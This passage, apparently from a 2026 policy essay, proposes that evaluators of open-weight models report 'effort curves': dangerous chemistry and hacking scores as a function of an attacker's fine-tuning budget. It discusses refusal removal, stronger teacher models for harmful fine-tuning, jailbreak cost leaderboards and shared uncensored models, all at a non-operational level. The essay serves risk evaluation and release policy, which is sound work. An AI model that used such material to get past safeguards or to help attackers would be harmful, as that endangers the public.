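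Kassianik and colleagues got the lower-budget scores by rescoring the completed runs, counting a challenge as unsolved if the agent had spent more than $0.80 on it. With this method, an evaluator can plot scores across a range of run-time budgets for the cost of running only the largest. But the agents ran without this limit, and might have done better if they had planned for it. The scores at lower budgets are therefore lower bounds, for much the same reason that scores from checkpoints of a long training run are.

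A score of 86.4% on Cybench also leaves less than 14 points for fine-tuning to add. The challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so recent models' training data may include some of the solutions. Measuring what fine-tuning adds to a model this strong requires newer and harder challenges.

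## How the cost of a capability changes after release

A developer can't change an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but the other things an attacker uses keep changing. Stronger models can write the training data, chip prices move, training methods improve, and other people share versions they have already modified. A measured effort curve can therefore go out of date.

The curve moves left when the same score costs less. If every cost falls by a factor of k, the later curve is

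F_later(c) = F(k × c),

so $1,000 buys what k × $1,000 used to buy, but the highest reachable score doesn't change. The curve moves up when attackers can reach scores that no budget could buy before. The invented model in the worked fit approached a score of 60 without reaching it, so cheaper chips alone would never get it to 65.

### Stronger teachers

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested what happens when only the teacher, the model that writes the training answers, improves. They kept Llama 3.3 70B and the set of harmless chemicals fixed. Llama recovered 38.8% of the gap on the chemical-weapons tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, and 71.1% with Claude 4 Opus, which came out less than a year later. Both figures use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, so they are comparable. Within both Anthropic's and OpenAI's model families, each newer release was a better teacher than the one before.

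Switching to the newer teacher added 32 points on average. Adding more data helped much less, and on some tasks going from 500 to 10,000 examples added nothing. Even switching from harmless to harmful training data, with the older teacher writing both, added only 17 points.

At the invented rate of 4 points per doubling, an attacker using the older teacher would need 256 times as much data (eight doublings) to match the newer one. Generating that much at $15 per million tokens would cost about $37,000. Generating the original amount with the newer teacher would cost about $730, even at five times the price per token. So the better teacher moves the curve left, and on tasks that had stopped improving with more data, it probably moves the curve up as well.

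The gains may be uneven, though. After Llama was trained on the older teacher's answers, the share of its answers that gave a correct method rose from zero to 11% on one task but fell from 23% to zero on another.

Claude 4 Opus is no longer a strong teacher by current standards. It scores 143 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An attacker repeating the experiment today could probably recover more than 71.1%, unless Llama itself has become the limit.

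### Chip prices

Cheaper chips would lower the cost of reaching a given capability, but chips have recently become more expensive to rent. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* put the median advertised price at $3.53 an hour.

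Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise since January at 35%, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%, although both news reports cite the same source.

These differences hardly matter for a small attack. At $2.74 an hour, one pass through the main chemistry dataset costs about $8 instead of $13. Generating the data costs about $145, and that price has probably fallen for a teacher model of fixed quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Those estimates date from 2025, so they don't reflect this year's increase in chip prices.

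### Better training methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the pretraining compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025. It includes improvements in post-training and fits its trend to the models that used compute most efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the researchers consider this method quite unreliable.

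If these rates applied to fine-tuning, a run that costs an attacker $1 million today would cost about $330,000 in a year at the lowest rate (a factor of 3 per year) and about $17,000 at the highest (a factor of 60).

But the rates may not apply, because someone who starts from finished weights can't use many of the improvements that produced those rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older network design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. The developer has already made both choices by the time an attacker downloads the model. The benefits of both changes also depend on the amount of compute, and fine-tuning attacks usually use very little.

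Better data can help fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that improvements in data quality may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Stronger teacher models are one source of better data, so an evaluator who applied MIRI's rate on top of the measured gain from a new teacher would probably count some of the improvement twice.

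A more relevant measurement would compare the best fine-tuning methods from two different years on the same open-weight model, using the same data and compute. The closest example here is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both use the same base model and that all the gains came from post-training. If so, a curve measured on the base model in June could have underestimated what further training would achieve. However, Z.ai says it scaled up post-training, so some of the gain may reflect more compute. An attacker might not be able to afford the same training.

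### First attackers and followers

A follower who copies a published method avoids the first attacker's failed runs, and one who downloads a modified model needs no training at all. Once somebody publishes a modified model, everyone else's curve starts at that model's score p:

F_after(0) ≥ p.

Publishing a fine-tuned model can move the curve left further than any fall in prices. Other attackers who want a higher score can continue training from the published model.

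Modified versions of recent open-weight models are easy to find. By 8 November 2026, versions with refusals removed were public for nine of the ten models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). The exception was OLMo-2-32B, an older model. The study's author has shared five modified versions of it with anyone who has an account on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original modified models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. On average, people repackaged each one 2.4 times, often compressing it to run on consumer hardware, so removing one account leaves copies available elsewhere. In late 2025, a new tool let people remove refusals with a single command, and output rose from about 89 new models a month to 338. One person or group modified models from 72 families in 79 days. That pace suggests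 a recent model rarely stays unmodified for long, but it doesn't show how many days pass between a release and the first modified copy. An evaluator could measure this delay by comparing release and upload dates.

An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found an average of 15,461 downloads per modified model. Fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so a few popular ones account for much of the total. A follower may not need their own hardware either, since 10a Labs found a commercial service selling access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens.

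Most of this evidence is about removing refusals, which was already cheap. Sharing an attack saves later attackers much more money when the first attack was expensive, but an attacker who spent $1 million improving a model's biology skills might keep the result secret. Companies that retrain a model and release the weights don't have an attacker's reasons for secrecy.

### Newer open-weight models

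A newer model doesn't change the old model's curve, but it may give attackers a better place to start. Their best score at each budget is then

H(c) = max { F_m(c) : m is an available open-weight model }.

If a newer model scores higher than the old one at every amount of fine-tuning the attacker can do, the old model's effort curve no longer matters to them. This can happen quickly. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, came out less than two months after Llama 3.3 70B. Without any added training, it beat both Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Kaunismaa and colleagues' harmless chemistry questions. An attacker who could run R1, which is much larger, may have had little reason to fine-tune Llama. The same may not be true for the weapons tasks.

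Epoch AI's scores show how the starting point has improved:

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the small differences mean little. The index measures general capability, so a newer model could still be weaker in one dangerous field if its developer filtered the training data.

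The lag between open and closed models roughly indicates when a closed model's capabilities will become available to download. Epoch AI found that the overall lag from January to May 2026 averaged four months. The lag in hacking skills may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind in October 2026. In July, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2. AISI's earlier estimate for open-weight models was six to ten months.

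CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of a closed model released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits, so an attacker may not have to remove any refusals to use it that way.

These lags may be underestimates. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The private results may exaggerate the gap, though, because private testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

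If closed models already exceed a dangerous threshold, an open-weight model may do so within a year. If a curve shows that bringing an older model up to that threshold costs $1 million, that barrier lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model that starts above the threshold. Attackers with modest hardware may wait longer for a model they can run, though Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched the best closed models within a year.

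### Re-pricing one point a year later

Llama recovers 38.8% of the gap at one point on the chemistry curve. Suppose the first attacker to reach that point worked for 40 hours at $50 an hour, in addition to paying for data and one training pass.

This example assumes that in the following year chips cost 40% more, answers of the same quality cost a ninth as much, and training methods don't improve. A follower with a published method needs four hours of work, while a follower who downloads the finished model needs one hour. These working hours are invented, and running the model costs extra in every case.

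| Cost | First attacker, originally | First attacker, a year later | Follower with the method | Follower with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $13 | $18 | $18 | $0 |
| Data | $145 | $16 | $16 | $0 |
| Labour | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $50 |
| Total | $2,158 | $2,034 | $234 | $50 |

The cost of data falls by a factor of nine, but the first attacker's total cost falls by only 6% because most of it is labour. Publishing the method cuts a follower's cost to about a ninth of the original total, and publishing the model cuts it to about a fortieth.

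The attacker could instead pay the original $15 per million tokens for a newer teacher, bringing the total to $2,163, almost the same as a year earlier. If the teacher improved as much as Claude did between the two versions tested, Llama would recover 71.1% of the gap instead of 38.8%. A follower who downloaded that Llama model would get the higher score for $50.

### When to repeat an assessment

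If the evaluator recorded chip-hours, tokens and working hours, they can recalculate the cost when prices change without doing new runs. A stronger teacher or a better training method does require new runs, but the evaluator can usually start by repeating the best attack at one or two budgets, and redo the rest of the curve only if the scores rise by more than the noise. If someone publishes a modified model, the evaluator should test it and use its score as the new starting point for attackers who build on it. Once a stronger open-weight model that the same attacker could run is released, it makes more sense to measure that model than to update the old curve.

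Six months is a reasonable maximum interval between checks, even without an obvious trigger, because most measured lags are between four and seven months.

Kaunismaa and colleagues recommend frequent reassessment and suggest that developers of open-weight models allow for future frontier models when testing before release. The test before release matters most, because nobody can recall the weights if a later assessment gives a worse result. In their chemistry experiment, a better teacher added 32 percentage points in less than a year. If a model falls short of a danger threshold by less than that, attackers may be able to push it past the threshold a year later with about the same effort.

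## Reporting capability at a given cost

Readers can use an effort curve only if they know what the evaluator tested and what the costs include, but developers usually publish much less. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b "did not reach High capability" in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training tools. Readers can't tell from this how much capability a small budget would add, or whether more spending would have changed the result.

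### A form for the finding

The table shows what a report should contain, with an invented example for an open-weight model called Model X.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and date of testing | Model X, 70 billion parameters, version 1.1, September 2026 |
| Test | Subject, size and scale | 1,000 unseen questions on finding errors in laboratory protocols, scored 0 to 100 |
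| Danger threshold | A score chosen before testing, and the reason for it | 55, the median expert's score |
| Attacks tried | General types and number of repeats | Supervised fine-tuning at every budget, reinforcement learning from $10,000 up; five seeds for the best settings |
| Run-time compute | The fixed allowance | One attempt per question, with a web browser |
| Unit of effort | The unit, what it covers and the date of the prices | Dollars for chips and generated data, at September 2026 prices |
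| Highest budget tested | The amount | $1 million |
| Still rising there? | The last gain, with its interval | Yes, by 4 points between $300,000 and $1 million (interval 1 to 7) |
| Cost to threshold | An amount, a range or a lower bound | More than $1 million, using the attacks listed |
| Left out of the cost | Every known omission | Labour, failed runs and laboratory work |

The scores go in a second table. Model X scores 9 as released because it refuses 70% of the questions. The curve therefore starts from a version that doesn't refuse.

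| Budget | Best score | 95% interval | Hours of work, not in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, refusals removed | 30 | 27 to 33 | 1 |
| $100 | 33 | 30 to 36 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 42 | 39 to 45 | 150 |
| $1 million | 51 | 48 to 54 | 2,000 |

These intervals reflect only the choice of questions. A real report should also show how much the results varied between training runs.

Including hours of work raises the cost of the least expensive attacks in the table by the largest proportion. At $50 an hour, 20 hours add $1,000 to the $100 attack, or ten times its listed cost. The 2,000 hours for the $1 million attack add $100,000, or 10%.

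The three budgets represent different attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) bases its budget tiers on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. A test that stops at $1 million therefore covers the spending of most known terrorist plots, but not that of a state or the best-funded group in Zhang's data.

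### The same evidence as a single score

A conventional report on Model X might contain one sentence: "After worst-case fine-tuning, the model scored 51, below the danger threshold of 55." The sentence is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the model passed.

The same sentence would describe another model that reached 51 for $100 and then stopped improving. Almost anyone could bring that model to 51, while an attacker with $100 could bring Model X only to 33. But someone with several million dollars might push Model X past 55, and the second model may have reached its limit. A government should therefore be more concerned about the second model if it is worried about lone attackers, and about Model X if it is worried about hostile states.

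If there is room for only one sentence, it should include the costs: "The attacks we tried raised Model X's score from 30 to 33 for $100, to 42 for $10,000 and to 51 for $1 million, at which point it was still rising towards the threshold of 55."

### Reading a result against a danger threshold

Here is Model X next to two other invented models, with the same test and the same threshold of 55.

| Model | $100 | $10,000 | $300,000 | $1 million | Result |
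|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 41 | 60 | 64 | 65 | Crossed within the budget |
| Z | 36 | 40 | 41 | 41 | Flat below the threshold |
| X | 33 | 42 | 47 | 51 | Still rising when the money ran out |

Model Y crosses the threshold of 55 for $10,000 or less. At $10,000 its interval runs from 57 to 63, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the result. A better attack could only lower the cost, so this finding holds even if the evaluator missed some attacks. Even if the interval had included 55, treating the threshold as crossed would be sensible, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

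Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. They recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and would suspend or postpone a release that crosses a "red line".

Model Z's flat curve supports only the claim that these attacks stopped raising its score at about 41, even with spending of up to $1 million. Before making that claim, the evaluator should check that the model's general ability is intact and that neither fresh data nor another training method raises the score further. Zloczower and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the data, the training objective, the optimiser and the number of updates, so a flat curve for one combination of these leaves many others untested.

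Unless testers find the best attack, simulated tampering gives only a better lower bound on what an attacker could extract, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe. The result therefore can't rule out that an attacker could extract more. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger making the same point to Canadian legislators in February 2026, when he said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

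Model X's score was still rising when the evaluator ran out of money, so the result doesn't support a claim that the model is safe. All the evaluator learned about the threshold is that these attacks need more than $1 million to reach it. A straight line through the scores at $10,000 and $1 million would reach 55 at about $8 million, which is within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. The real cost could be much lower or higher, or the curve could level off at 53. The developer should either pay for more tests or make the release decision as if an attacker could cross the threshold.

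A developer may also argue that a model adds little risk because similar ones are already available. To test this, the evaluator should run the same attacks on the best existing open-weight models and compare the curves at each budget. Small increases can still add up across releases. If each of five releases scores 3 points above the last, the fifth is 15 points above the starting level, though no single increase looked large. Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn about this gradual rise.

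### Other security measures in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the average cost of finding a "universal jailbreak" for flagship models from four companies. It defines a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting a model that gets it to comply with more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on the models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold across models.

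For models that never failed, the leaderboard gives a lower bound on the cost of an attack, marked with a ">" sign. As a simplified example, if 1,000 random attacks on a model all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need more than 330 attempts on average. At a hypothetical $2 per attempt, that would cost more than $660.

That bound applies only to random search. On the models with weaker safeguards, experts who chose the combinations themselves found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in half as many attempts. Effort curves based on randomly chosen training data have the same weakness.

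The leaderboard measures how hard it is to make a model comply, which gives little information about how capable the model is. Making an open-weight model comply usually costs close to nothing. But the leaderboard's reporting format would suit an effort curve well, because readers can see at once whether a price is an estimate or only a minimum.

Kassianik and colleagues tested security agents and reported both the success rate under a spending cap and the cost per solved challenge. Cost per solve can be misleading on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest on their hacking test, at $0.42, but it refused 90.6% of attempts and solved only 9.4%. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solve.

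Average cost also hides diminishing returns. Raising the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 produced about four more solves, each costing about four and a half times the earlier average.

The published costs per solve are probably about three times too high. The researchers ran each of the 39 challenges three times, and they seem to have divided the cost of all three runs by the average number of solves in one. For example, DeepSeek v4 Pro's total of $64.58 is more than twice the most that 39 attempts could cost under its cap of $0.75 per attempt. Comparisons between models are still fair, but someone using these figures to estimate an attacker's actual spending would probably overestimate it. The researchers list the costs their dollar figures omit, including storage and analysts' time.

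### What testers published in 2026

No developer or government tester seems to have published a full attacker effort curve for an open-weight model in 2026, although one from late in the year could have been missed. The closest result from a developer is still the plot in OpenAI's 2025 study, which shows one biology score against training steps but doesn't include costs.

Government testers have reported results under a fixed token limit. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 had up to 100 million tokens per attempt to attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

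The agencies report no fine-tuning, so this result belongs at the zero-training end of an effort curve. They tested Kimi K3 before its planned open-weight release, which would have been a good time to measure how much capability $10,000 of fine-tuning would add.

Other assessments summarize the evidence even more briefly. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI combined its results into one capability measure and compared DeepSeek V4's cost-efficiency with that of GPT-5.4 mini. That comparison covers the cost of running the model, which matters to attackers too, but not what they could gain by training it. The model card *Muse Glimmer 30B*, for an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, gives a risk level of "moderate or lower" for each of three fields and marks the levels for cyber and loss of control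 as "inferred".

Evaluators who follow current guidance already do much of the work needed to plot an effort curve. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. They also describe four groups of attackers: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources similar to those of the model's developer. An evaluator could set a budget for each group and report a score at each budget.

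### Objections

A price in dollars can look more exact than it is. The cost of an attack depends on chip prices, luck and the evaluator's skill, so a figure like $9,640 would be too precise. Round budgets and wide intervals mostly solve this problem. A single score after fine-tuning depends on the same skill and luck, so leaving out the cost only makes the uncertainty harder to see. Rough prices can still be useful for comparisons. When Timm and colleagues estimated their costs in other ways, the ranking of the models stayed the same even though the dollar amounts changed.

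A more serious objection is that the tests are only proxies for real harm. Wallace and colleagues say that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for important steps. The simulated network that UK AISI and CAISI used had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Any single score has this weakness too, but fine-tuning can make it worse, because training on data that resembles the test may raise the score much more than the real skill. Evaluators should run the best model at each budget on a second test in a different format. If only the first score rises, the curve mostly reflects practice at that test. Even two tests can't show whether someone could complete the laboratory work, so evaluators should report the result as a score, never as a probability of harm.

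Critics can also fairly object that the cost of an attack does not show how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people could carry out a $100 attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying it in a given year. The expected number of attempts is 0.1 a year. If ten groups could carry out a $1 million attack and each has a 2% chance of trying it in a given year, the expected number is 0.2, so the more expensive attack is more likely. An effort curve shows what each group could achieve if it tried, but estimating risk also requires knowing the number of groups, their motives and the harm they could do.

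An attacker may be limited by something other than money. Zhang treats money as one of six attributes, along with technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure and time. Zhang places changing a model's weights at the fourth of five levels of technical skill. Time can also matter. The 2,000 hours in the Model X report would take one person about a year, but about one in five US terrorism cases with usable records involved ten days of planning or less.

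The evaluator can partly address this by reporting working hours and required skills, and by drawing separate curves for attackers with and without expert data. But as Tse and colleagues point out, people without expertise can still use a model that a skilled team has already modified and shared.

If each budget is three times the one below it and gets the same number of runs, testing all the smaller budgets adds at most half the cost of testing the largest. A developer who already plans a $1 million worst-case test could get the whole curve for at most another $500,000. An evaluator with less money can stop at $10,000 and report that as the highest budget tested. An evaluator who can afford only one run at the highest budget should report that too.

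### What to publish

A published curve could help attackers choose a model and decide how much to spend. Timm and colleagues raise a similar concern about closed models: if one model refuses to help someone, that person can look for another that will. They shared full transcripts of successful attacks only with the affected companies, which can still improve their safeguards. Warning developers privately is less useful for open-weight models, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

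Wallace and colleagues published a general description of their method but kept the modified weights private. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the help the description would give attackers. The same principle applies to publishing an effort curve.

| Safe to publish in most cases | For reviewers only |
|---|---|
| Model version, test subject and size, danger threshold | Test questions and the model's answers |
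| General types of attack and number of repeats | Prompts, code and training settings |
| Rounded budgets, number of examples, scores and intervals | Training data and its sources |
| Whether the curve was still rising, and what the costs omit | Scores for individual steps of a harmful task |

The modified weights should stay on the evaluator's secured machines, where reviewers can test them if necessary. Even reviewers rarely need a copy, and a leaked one would let others use the modified model without doing the fine-tuning themselves.

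When a curve is published matters more than any single detail in it. Publishing before the model's release does little harm, because the developer can still delay or cancel the release if the result is bad. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI arranged for vetted security partners to test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, and a stage like that would leave time to measure and review a curve. If an evaluator finds that $100 is enough to make an already released model dangerous, they should tell the developer and the relevant government agency first. The public version could then give a broad range, such as "under $10,000", without naming the type of attack that worked best.

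When so much stays private, the public has to rely on the reviewers. They should be able to publish whether they agree with the conclusion without the developer's approval, which METR needed.
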